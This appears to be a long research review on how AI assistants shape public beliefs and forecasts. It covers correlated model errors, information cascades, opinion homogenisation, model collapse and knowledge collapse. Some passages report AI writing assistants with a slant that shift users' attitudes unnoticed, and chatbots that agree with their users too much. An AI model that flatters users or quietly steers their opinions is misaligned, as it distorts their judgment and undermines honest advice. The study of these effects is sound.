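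Douven then used earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each model, which improved the score on the 94 newer questions to 0.241. That is only slightly better than always answering 50%, so much of the gain may have come from making the forecasts less confident. The weighted forecast still had some skill, since it gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the simple average.

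Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to receive larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while accuracy made almost no difference. With only 15 models, that pattern could be due to chance. Nine models received negative weights, so the combined forecast went down when theirs went up. Nobody comparing a few chatbots by eye would weight them that way. Even good weights can't add information that none of the models has. On the first 208 questions, the market price from August 2025, when the last model's training ended, had a Brier score half that of the models' simple average.

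Letting assistants discuss a question may help only if they use different models. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Asking the same chatbot again in a new window can average out some of its random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

People may also trust agreement between assistants too much. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same to the user whether it is right or wrong. If three assistants are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous yes-or-no answer is right about 98% of the time. If they share one answer on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, a unanimous answer is right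 about 86% of the time. A user who assumes independence would then be overconfident by about 12 percentage points.

In the main experiment of *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people predicted strangers' incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Having three advisers instead of one raised people's accuracy from about 71% to 74% on incomes and from 64% to 68% on dating, but made no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

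People often gave in to unanimous panels even when the panels were wrong. On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers disagreed with them, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed. The advisers were simple statistical models that were right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations, so people may respond differently to well-known chatbots.

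People can keep more of the benefit of averaging by making their own estimate before they see the AI's. Similarly, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) found that two AI models made better forecasts after seeing the median human forecast, but that averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested the value of separate judgments on more than 41,000 human decisions, from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In their procedure, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. Using existing data, the researchers calculated that this procedure would be about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person would be needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

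Even separate judgments often contained the same mistakes. When the first person disagreed with the AI, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time if it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time if it was wrong. Some cases evidently mislead both people and AI, and averaging their judgments can't remove those errors.

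## Whether AI use makes people's opinions more alike

AI assistants can make people's opinions more alike if they give different people similar answers, people adopt those answers, and the adopted views last. The assistants' answers are clearly similar, though researchers disagree about how similar. Experiments also show that people take ideas and positions from AI. Few of these experiments measured whether people's views became more alike, and the largest one that did found no convergence.

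### How similar AI answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests from real conversations to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Software scored how similar each pair of answers was in meaning, from close to 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

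Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, so a similarity score of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that same-request pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

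Jiang and colleagues' best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. They saw two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled answers from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%, so the answers were even more uniform than the original description suggested. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. To show that models are more uniform than people, researchers need people's answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that AI had written most of them.

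Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, made this comparison for three creative tasks, including Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human response as "covered" if at least one AI response was close to it in meaning. A second sample of people, equal in size to the AI sample, covered about 89% of the human responses. The models covered 35% to 47% on average, depending on the task, and missed unusual responses most often. Combining models increased coverage, but by less with each model added. The models were small and are now dated, so current assistants may do better.

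Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied factual claims, which are closer than fan fiction to beliefs about the world. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, they extracted 70 million claims from 27 models' answers on 155 topics. They measured variety as the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the actual mix. Variety generally rose between late 2022 and 2025, but every model still offered less than the top 40 pages of a Google search. Giving models search results increased variety, and larger models produced less variety than smaller ones. The measure counts false claims along with true ones, so some of the web's extra variety may come from false claims.

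*IssueBench* (2025) found that models had consistent slants on a wide range of political issues when they helped people write. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites a follow-up study in which different companies' models had similar slants. Models can also give very similar probabilities for future events, as they did in the World Cup forecasts.

### Wording, ideas and beliefs

Most research on homogenisation, a fall in the variety of people's views, compares what people write. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which people using ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas, and in which AI help made individual stories more creative but also more like each other. These results don't show that the writers came to believe the same things, because two people can let an assistant phrase their essays in the same way and still disagree about an election.

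Writing with AI can change beliefs too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. The assistant's slant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* later found the same effect on other topics, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Suggestions that appeared while people wrote shifted their attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text. Most participants didn't notice the slant, and warning them about it didn't reduce the effect. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none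 of the suggested text.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, based on interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then developed what the AI had suggested. They still felt in full control, because they could always edit the text.

In these experiments, average opinions moved toward the AI's position, but an average can move without people becoming more alike. Suppose three people rate their support for a policy at 20, 50 and 80. If an assistant raises each rating by 10 points, they end at 30, 60 and 90, as far apart as before. If each person instead moves a third of the way toward an answer of 80, they end at 40, 60 and 80. The average rises to 60 in both cases, but in the second the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrinks from 60 points to 40. Researchers have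 to measure the spread of opinions to tell these cases apart.

### Whether people's views end up closer together

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured the spread of opinions in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on proposals about subjects such as taxes, climate policy and chatbots. Most participants then discussed their topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group talked to a model about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade, so the experiment is closer to ordinary use than most persuasion studies are.

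People's answers moved by about one point on a 0–10 scale but didn't converge. Their standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points. The difference from the control group could be chance (p = 0.07), so the result isn't good evidence that chatbots divide people, but it does make a large convergence on these questions unlikely. The gap between Democrats and Republicans didn't change noticeably.

The proposals came from earlier "deliberative polls", in which people read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. Those discussions reduced the standard deviation by 0.13 points and narrowed the gap between the parties. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may not have had this effect because they agree with their users more than a political opponent would. Some people without a firm view may also have formed one during the conversation, moving them away from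 the middle of the scale.

If people talk to chatbots instead of to one another, the public could end up more divided than it would have been, even if the chatbots themselves don't divide people. This depends on whom people would otherwise have talked to, since a conversation with a like-minded friend is very different from a deliberative poll.

Views can also converge for reasons unrelated to a conversation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that, among people who took part in a deliberation, the spread of answers narrowed on 91% of survey questions, and by more than 10% on almost half of the questions. But the spread also narrowed on nearly every question in the control group, and by more than 10% on 14% of them. Without a control group, a before-and-after comparison of AI users could easily make this kind of convergence look like an effect of AI.

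*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) comes closest to a test of people and AI exchanging opinions over many rounds. The human-only network ended with the most varied opinions. In the mixed network of people and AI, views seemed to converge faster and negative opinions disappeared. The researchers ran each of these two networks only once, so the difference could be due to the particular people who took part.

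The experiment on sycophancy and decisions described earlier did find convergence, but its tasks included tax bills and company earnings, on which a chatbot often has useful information. People disagree about political proposals partly because their values differ, and more information may not settle those disagreements. Forecasting public events is probably more like the tax and earnings tasks, so AI could make people's forecasts more alike while leaving their political opinions as varied as before.

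### When people see one another's judgments

People also learn from what others say, and the others may have consulted the same AI. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models people who take turns judging whether a news story is real or fake. Each person has a private impression of the story and sees the same AI verdict, along with all earlier judgments.

A perfectly rational person would give each independent source a weight that depends on how often it is right. For a source that is right a share a of the time,

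weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

The person adds up the weights for "real", subtracts those for "fake", and chooses the side with more weight.

Suppose each person's own impression is right 70% of the time, which gives it a weight of 0.85, and the AI is right 75% of the time, which gives it a weight of 1.10. Because the AI's weight is larger, the first person repeats its verdict even when their own impression disagrees. The second person learns nothing new from that judgment, so they repeat the verdict too, and so does everyone after them. This is an information cascade, in which people's own impressions no longer affect what they say. In the model, a cascade starts immediately whenever the AI is at least as accurate as one person's impression.

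If the AI is right only 60% of the time, its weight is 0.41 and the first person follows their own impression. If that impression agrees with the AI, the two together outweigh any later person's impression, and a cascade starts with the second person. If the first two people both disagree with the AI, a cascade starts against the AI.

A cascade preserves the AI's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. The table gives the chance that the group ends up agreeing on the right answer when each person's impression is right 70% of the time.

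| | People give the AI more weight than their own impression | People give the AI less weight than their own impression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is right | 100% | 89% |
| AI is wrong | 0% | 62% |
| Overall, if the AI is right 75% of the time | 75% | 82% |

Each person in the left-hand column acts rationally, but the group does worse than if everyone had trusted the AI less. Following the AI from the start is better for the group only if the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time.

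The agreement can also mislead people who see it. If 11 people repeat the verdict of an AI that is right 75% of the time, the chance that they are right is still 75%. Someone who assumed they were 11 independent judges, each right 70% of the time, would be more than 99.9% sure of the verdict. People could become badly overconfident by reading an online discussion in which everyone had asked the same assistant.

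Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an earlier experiment, in which 480 groups of 11 participants judged news stories. The AI was right 75% of the time, while people's own impressions were right about 51.5% of the time. Fully rational participants who knew this would have given the AI about 18 times as much weight as their own impression, and every group would have followed the AI from the start.

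Participants gave the AI's verdict far less weight. Those who recorded their own judgment before seeing the verdict gave it about half the weight of their own impression (0.49, with a plausible range of 0.33 to 0.67). For them, it still counted as much as about 3.5 earlier judgments by other participants, compared with about 6.1 for people who saw the verdict first. The average participant therefore didn't give the AI enough weight to start a cascade, but about 20% gave it at least as much weight as their own impression.

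In this experiment, people would have been right much more often if they had all copied the AI. Judging independently kept their opinions varied, but most of that variety came from people being wrong. The AI gave only its answer, with no explanation. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, full conversations changed far more minds than one-line hints, so an assistant that explains its answer could lead many more people to follow it.

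Cascades should be weaker when people share probabilities, because a person who moves from 80% to 70% reveals doubt that a one-word answer like "real" would hide. Cascades may therefore matter less among careful forecasters than among people who just say who will win.

### Personalised answers and rival assistants

If assistants adapt their answers to each user, people may keep more of their different views, as in the earlier calculation for sycophancy. Different companies' assistants could also shift people's opinions in different directions. *POW* (2025) found that some companies' models expressed a wider range of political views than others, although extreme authoritarian positions were rare. But Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how the six models they studied changed people's views. If that is typical, having several popular assistants does little at present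 to keep people's political opinions different.

Even large differences between assistants may not preserve much variety. Suppose half the public uses one assistant and half uses another, their answers differ by d, and people choose between them for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. If everyone gives their assistant the advice weight w, then

new dispersion = (1 − w)² × old dispersion + w²d²/4

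Suppose people's estimates start with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each person moves halfway toward the AI's answer (w = 0.5). If everyone gets the same answer, the variance of their estimates falls to 25% of its original level. If half get one answer and half get another 20 points away, it falls to 31%. The two answers would have to be almost 70 points apart to keep the variance unchanged.

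It matters much more if people choose an assistant that shares their views. Suppose half the public starts at 30% and the other half at 70%. The lower half consults an assistant that gives 40%, and the upper half consults one that gives 60%. If everyone again moves halfway, the variance in beliefs falls only to 56% of its original level.

### How long convergence would last

None of these experiments tracked the variation in people's views for months. The follow-up of persuasive conversations described earlier gives a rough guide, since about 15% of the AI's effect on opinions remained after five to ten months. Suppose one conversation moves everyone halfway toward the same answer, so that the variance of their views falls to 25% of its original level. If 15% of each person's shift remains months later, the variance will have recovered to about 86% of its original level.

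Repeated use could prevent this recovery, because someone who asks again before the effect has faded may move closer to the AI's answer each time. Effects on forecasts also don't need to last as long as effects on political opinions to matter. If an assistant makes voters' expectations more alike in the week before an election, this could influence how they vote even if the effect fades afterwards.

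### Harmful and harmless convergence

Convergence is harmless when it comes from people learning the right answer, for example from an assistant that correctly calculates how a tax change will affect them. Counting this as lost diversity would wrongly treat learning as a harm.

When beliefs can be checked against outcomes, convergence is harmful if the shared belief predicts worse than the average of people's earlier forecasts, even if it predicts better than the typical person's earlier forecast. It is also harmful if people become more certain than the outcomes justify.

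Looking separately at the questions the AI gets wrong also helps. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and everyone copies it, the public is also right 90% of the time, but it never corrects the assistant's mistakes. If people are right on some of the remaining 10%, they still have knowledge of their own. Lu and colleagues simulated a way to keep that knowledge, in which each person sees a verdict from a different AI. The group's accuracy rose from 85% to 99% when each AI was right 85% of the time and the users were a mixture of cautious and trusting people. The simulated AIs made independent mistakes. Real assistants share many errors, so they would help much less.

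Political opinions can't be checked against outcomes, so Hewitt and colleagues propose comparing AI's effect with that of deliberative polls, on the grounds that people generally accept balanced discussion as a fair way to change minds. In their experiment, the average changes in opinion after AI conversations tended to match those in the polls. This is somewhat reassuring about the direction in which the models moved people, but people who deliberate can still be wrong. If a disagreement is about values, there may be no reason to want it to shrink.

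Variety can also have benefits that take time to appear. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who learn skills by imperfectly copying the best performer. In the model, AI makes copying more accurate but its results less varied. Populations that let AI do most of the work were ahead at first, but those that used it only for help overtook them after 18 generations, because their more varied attempts occasionally produced something better for others to copy. The model assumes that AI reduces variety, so it isn't evidence that AI actually does. But forecasting could suffer a similar loss if an unusual way of thinking about an event disappears before anyone finds out that it was right.

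## What happens when AI learns from beliefs it has shaped

Beliefs that people get from AI can influence its later answers. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a recession is coming, accepts the answer and repeats it in a blog post. A later model trains on the post, or an assistant finds it online when someone else asks the same question. The post then looks like independent support for the original answer, even if that answer was wrong.

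AI could also slow the supply of new evidence. People who get a good enough answer from an assistant have less reason to investigate a question themselves and publish what they find. That leaves less evidence for other people and future AI models to learn from.

### How much AI text is already online

After correcting for AI detectors' mistakes, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of the web pages open to automated crawlers in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. It was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central, which include small business and personal pages. The paper also cites an audit that found signs of AI use in roughly 9% of US newspaper articles in summer 2025, mostly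 in small local papers.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that about 16% of the sources that AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment were themselves AI-generated.

These shares don't show how many beliefs came from AI. A journalist may use AI to tidy up a story based on her own interviews, while someone who got a forecast from a chatbot may repeat it in their own words, which no detector would catch.

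### Where beliefs settle when people and AI learn from each other

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, built a mathematical model of people and an AI that repeatedly learn from each other. Everyone starts with one equally reliable signal about some quantity and never receives any more evidence. At each step, people combine what they hear from one another with the AI's answer, and the AI's answer moves toward people's current beliefs:

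new belief = (1 − β) × average of what the person hears + β × AI's answer

new AI answer = ρ × old AI answer + (1 − ρ) × average of people's beliefs

Here β is how much the person relies on the AI, and ρ is the AI's refresh parameter, with values near 1 meaning slow updating. Both averages are weighted because people listen to some acquaintances more than others, and the AI's training data may represent some people more than others.

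Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, with or without the AI. Because the signals are equally reliable, the best shared belief is the simple average of the signals. The "learning gap" is the distance between that average and the belief people reach, and the AI helps if it makes the gap smaller.

In an example with two people, person 1 gives a weight of 0.8 to their own belief and 0.2 to person 2's, while person 2 gives 0.6 to their own belief and 0.4 to person 1's. Their first signals put the chance of an event at 70% and 40% respectively, so the best shared belief is 55%. With an AI, β and ρ are both 0.5.

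| | Weight of person 1's first signal | Final shared belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible | 0.5 | 55% |
| No AI | 0.667 | 60% |
| AI trained equally on both people | 0.5625 | 56.9% |
| AI trained 80% on person 1 | 0.75 | 62.5% |

Without AI, person 1's signal gets too much weight because person 2 listens to person 1 more than the reverse. An AI trained equally on both people corrects most of this imbalance, while one trained mainly on person 1 makes it worse.

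The equally trained AI still settles at 56.9%, above the correct 55%, because it learns from beliefs that conversation has already distorted. Its first answer is 55%, but by then the two people have talked and moved to 64% and 52%. Those beliefs average 58%, so the AI's next answer is 56.5%.

The same calculation works for any network. Let T be the table of weights that people give one another, α the row of training weights, B a table with each person's β on its diagonal, and p(0) the column of first signals. With I as the identity matrix,

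final belief = (α + zT) p(0) / (1 + sum of the entries of z), where z = (1 − ρ) α (I − (I − B)T)⁻¹

In the two-person case, the formula shows that the AI helps if person 1 has between 13% and 67% of the training weight. That is a wide range, but a designer can't be sure of staying inside it without knowing who has too much influence.

### Fast updating and unequal groups

Slow updating keeps the AI closer to the signals it first learned from. In the two-person example, if the AI trains equally on both people, the final weight on person 1's signal is 0.52 with slow updating (ρ = 0.9) and 0.58 with fast updating (ρ = 0.1). But slow updating also preserves badly chosen training weights. If 80% of the training weight is on person 1, the final weight on that person's signal is 0.78 with slow updating and 0.74 with fast updating.

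Acemoglu and colleagues prove a more general result for a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly within their own group. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, essentially no set of training weights would shrink the learning gap across a whole range of such societies, however much each group relies on the AI. If the AI updates more slowly, a range of weights would.

The test is very demanding, so failing it doesn't mean that a fast AI makes a typical public worse off. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range has to include societies where two members of the same group are more than 40 times as likely to be linked as members of different groups. Slow updating also has no downside in this model, because no new evidence arrives after the start. Outside the model, it can leave an assistant with outdated forecasts, however well its designers have balanced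 its training data.

The two-group case also shows how unbalanced training data can do harm. Suppose the majority is two thirds of the population. Without AI, the majority's signals get 67% of the weight if the groups mix freely, but close to 80% if they hardly mix, because members of the majority have more contacts. If both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority has more than 80% of the training weight, the AI always widens the learning gap, and the gap grows with segregation.

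Giving the minority extra weight doesn't reliably fix the problem. When people rely on the AI only a little, training it mainly on the minority helps at moderate levels of segregation. It overcorrects when the groups mix well and fails when they are almost completely separate.

### One assistant or several specialised ones

Specialised AI systems do better in this model. Suppose one community has first-hand evidence about a hospital and another about a local job market. A "local aggregator" for each topic learns only from the community with evidence on that topic. That community also relies on the aggregator more than the other community does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that these systems improve beliefs on both topics compared with having no AI.

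Replacing separate AI systems for each topic with a single system that uses the same training weights for every topic makes beliefs worse on at least one topic. For example, suppose one community has no first-hand evidence about the job market. If the system gives that community 70% of the weight, then 70% of what it learns about the job market comes from people with no first-hand evidence about it.

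This result assumes that designers know who is well informed about what. It may also underestimate general assistants, which don't have to give a source the same weight on every question. An assistant that searches Danish newspapers to answer a question about a Danish election already works partly like a local aggregator.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The aggregation model describes where beliefs settle but doesn't cover how confident people are. It also can't show whether AI makes people's beliefs more alike, since everyone in the model ends up agreeing anyway.

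*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) also models confidence. In each round of the model, every person makes a new, imperfect measurement, tells the AI what they believe and receives its summary of everyone's beliefs. People treat the summary as independent evidence even though it includes their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count some evidence twice, and the AI learns from their inflated confidence.

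If N is the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's stated certainty, and λ₂ the weight people give to the AI's, then a false belief becomes permanent when

N × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which old evidence grows each time it passes from people to the AI and back. If the factor is 1.1, a piece of evidence has about 117 times its original weight after 50 round trips. New measurements can't outweigh it, so early errors dominate and people become ever more certain of them. If the factor is below 1, the effect of repetition fades and beliefs eventually reach the truth.

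With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large country has not necessarily crossed it. The model also assumes that nobody ever realises the AI has been learning from them.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this loop in about 838,000 real chatbot conversations. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages tended to fall faster after the site switched to newer versions of GPT. When the researchers compared each heavy user's messages over time, all six measures of variety fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a poor guide to what they believe, so this is weak evidence that the loop is changing beliefs.

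### Training on AI text

Models that train on earlier models' output can lose variety and accuracy, a process called model collapse. Rare cases disappear first. If you roll a fair die ten times, you have a 16% chance of never rolling a 2, and a model that learned only from those rolls would treat a 2 as impossible. Similarly, if 5% of articles say an outsider could win an election, a sample of 20 articles has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Real training sets are much larger, so this loss is more likely to matter for subjects that few people write about.

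Whether models collapse depends largely on how much human-made data they receive. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse typically appears within a few generations if each round of training includes too little fresh real data. Adding to the real data instead of replacing it can reduce collapse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) found that accumulating data this way can't make models better from one round to the next, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculated that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

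AI forecasts improved quickly through 2025 and 2026 while AI text was spreading across the web. If training on that text was already making models worse, other improvements more than made up for it.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows why people might keep using AI even if this made everyone worse off. In its model, two people share a task, and each can do their part by hand, use AI or do nothing. In one example, doing it by hand takes 2 units of effort and using AI takes 1.5. A part done by hand is worth 2.25 to both partners, and a part done with AI is worth the same at first but less as AI use spreads.

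In Baumann and colleagues' model, people switch to AI until half of them use it. At that point, the saved effort no longer makes up for the poorer result, and the average payoff has fallen from 2.5 to 2.25. They name journalism among the tasks at risk. But they assume that AI work is never better than human work and that it gets worse whenever more people use AI, so the model leaves out any progress in AI.

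### Retrieving AI text

An assistant that searches the web can draw on AI-written text without being retrained. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this by having models answer questions from a set of web pages, turn their answers into articles, and either add those articles to the set or replace existing pages with them. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. It also cited its own articles more often than the original pages, even after the researchers adjusted for quality.

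Ten answers to a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch initially named a varied mix of people. After five rounds, every answer named exactly the same people. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, the answers settled on different names, so the final agreement depended partly on which articles the model happened to write early on.

Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, left out factual questions and did not simulate new human writing, so their test of the feedback loop included nothing to correct it. Many forecasting questions are more like the ones they used than like factual questions, because the web contains several defensible answers and no settled one.

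Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, found that when 67% of the available pages came from AI, more than 80% of the pages that the search returned did too, yet the accuracy of the answers stayed stable. The danger is that the sources look varied but may offer few independent checks if one is wrong.

### When people gather less evidence

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI answers reduce people's efforts to learn. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how interest rates are likely to move, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. When people study a problem, they learn about their own case and also add a little to what everyone knows, but they ignore this public benefit when deciding how much to study. An AI that gives good personal advice therefore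 leads them to study less, and public knowledge shrinks.

The stock also loses value as the world changes. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by its precision, X, which is one divided by the variance of the public's error. From one period to the next,

1 / new X = 1 / (X + new evidence) + drift

Suppose some quantity drifts by about 7 points a year, and people gather just enough new evidence each year to start the next with a typical error of 10 points. If they gather half as much, the typical error rises to 11.3 points and stays there. If they gather none, it reaches about 24 points after ten years and keeps growing. A moderate fall in effort therefore does limited damage, but a continuing fall could do much more.

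That depends on how readily people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which the model measures as an elasticity. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 34%. When X is close to zero, the reward is proportional to √X, so effort is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. Offsetting the drift takes effort proportional to X². If the elasticity is above 4, effort therefore falls faster than the effort needed to maintain knowledge as X shrinks, and a society with very little general knowledge loses the rest.

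Below 4, AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't create this trap. Above 4, a society that starts with enough knowledge can keep it, unless the AI's personal advice becomes so accurate that knowledge collapses however much the society started with. In both cases, better AI advice can help people for a while, but beyond some level of accuracy it makes them worse off in the long run. Better ways of sharing human knowledge always help.

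People in this model know how little evidence they have, so as knowledge disappears, their forecasts become vaguer and lose resolution but stay calibrated. Real people could easily become overconfident as well if fluent AI answers hid how old or thin the evidence was.

### Objections to the knowledge-collapse model

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) accept that people who study less may leave others with less to learn from, but make five objections to the model. The most serious is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. This elasticity probably varies a lot between fields, since doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, while someone with a casual question may stop looking as soon as a chatbot answers.

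They also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues partly allow for this in an extension where AI generates data and checks it against the truth. Knowledge then never falls to zero, although better personal advice still reduces it. But the extension holds the amount AI discovers constant. If discovery grows with AI's abilities, total knowledge could rise even as people study less.

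The other objections are that the model does not allow for new kinds of knowledge, that people have raised similar alarms since Socrates worried about writing, and that governments could hardly enforce the proposed limits on AI accuracy. Past false alarms are a reason for caution about this one, though writing and printing stored people's reasoning rather than doing it for them. How hard the problem is to fix does not affect whether it is real.

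Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, so it leaves out older people who could pass on what they know. In the model, personal advice is also worthless to someone without general knowledge. This assumption seems too strong, because a household can benefit from a good mortgage recommendation without understanding interest rates.

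Kallel and El Louadi suggest a way to test the model. If it is right, AI advice should eventually get worse in fields where people have largely stopped sharing what they learn. Programming may be the first field to check.

### Which questions people stop asking in public

Programmers used to post their questions on the website Stack Overflow, where anyone could read the answers. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million questions posted between November 2020 and November 2025. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of new questions was about 80% below its earlier trend.

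Easy questions declined fastest. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of Python questions before ChatGPT to about 7%, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly in subjects that people had already discussed a lot, where AI had plenty of training data. The share of questions about rarer subjects grew.

Advanced questions make up a growing share of the total, but people are probably asking fewer of them in public because the total has shrunk. If Python questions also fell by 80%, the number of basic ones was about 96% below trend and the number of advanced ones about 28% below.

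These figures show that people stopped asking questions publicly, but they don't show that people stopped learning. Many presumably ask a chatbot now, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents. Even if no knowledge is lost, other people can't read or correct it there. Han and colleagues warn that results from one website for programmers may not apply to other fields.

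The pattern would apply only partly to news. Almost no data exists about a new event, so AI can't replace the first person to report it. It can more easily replace explanations of familiar topics, such as how an election system works. Reporting is also paid work, whereas people asked and answered questions on Stack Overflow for free. If AI reduced the supply of news, it would probably do so by taking readers and income from publishers, an effect the Stack Overflow data can't show.

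Forecasting sites that collect free predictions from the public are a closer match. Their users could start asking an assistant for a forecast instead of working one out, probably first on routine questions with plenty of past data. The sites might receive as many forecasts as before but get less information from them.

### How new evidence corrects the loop

The strongest reason to doubt that errors will keep circulating is the steady arrival of evidence that doesn't come from AI. Votes are counted and inflation figures are published regardless of what anyone predicted. The aggregation model leaves out this evidence, and including it changes the result.

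Suppose the public and the AI both start 10 points from the truth, with β and ρ again at 0.5, and people give 10% weight to new, accurate reporting in every round. If the AI learns only from people, the public's error halves in 13 rounds. If the AI also retrieves the reporting and gives it the same weight, the error halves in seven. Without any reporting, the error would never shrink. Live retrieval can therefore speed up the correction if it finds the reporting rather than pages that repeat old AI answers.

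In the lock-in model, people stay wrong despite new evidence because that evidence consists of noisy private measurements, which repeated opinions can outweigh. A published election result is much harder to outweigh. False beliefs are more likely to last when a question stays open for decades or its outcome is hard to observe, as with the long-run effects of a policy.

But an outcome settles only one question, and overconfidence can be seen only across many questions. New events can therefore keep the public well informed about what has happened without making its forecasts any less overconfident.

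Live retrieval also depends on someone having reported the story. The day after a national election, an assistant can find thousands of pages that give the result. But if someone asks whether the main employer in a small town will close, the only independent source may be a local newspaper. If the paper has no reporter on the story, the assistant may find only pages based on an earlier assistant's guess.

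## How to measure the effect on a whole population

To learn whether AI assistants make public beliefs better calibrated, more alike or more overconfident, researchers would need to ask a representative group of people for probabilities on hundreds of events, record what AI assistants answered at the time, and wait for the outcomes. No published study appears to have done all of this. Researchers have tried most of the steps separately, but usually on stock trades, web clicks or quiz answers instead of forecasts.

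### A forecasting panel

Suppose researchers recruit 3,000 adults who match the population in age, education, political views and internet use. Each month the researchers write 50 new questions about events with a clear outcome within a year, such as whether unemployment will rise or a particular bill will pass. Each person answers a random 15 of them. Over a year, this gives 600 questions with about 900 answers each.

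Researchers should choose the questions before they see any AI forecasts. Some questions should be about events with no prediction market, since an assistant can copy a market's price. Reversing the wording for half of the panel also helps, so that some people estimate the chance that unemployment will rise and others the chance that it won't. Otherwise a general tendency to answer "yes" could look like a mistaken belief about the economy.

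Surveys must let people answer "don't know", because AI may change how often they do. Anyone who gives that answer should then be asked for their best guess. Without those guesses, AI can seem to have changed everyone's beliefs when it has mainly changed who answers. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer and the other 40 say "don't know". The 60 are 70% confident on average and right 70% of the time. With AI, the other 40 answer too, with 80% confidence on average, and are right 65% of the time. All 100 together are now 74% confident on average and right 68% of the time, so they look overconfident by 6 points, although the first 60 haven't changed.

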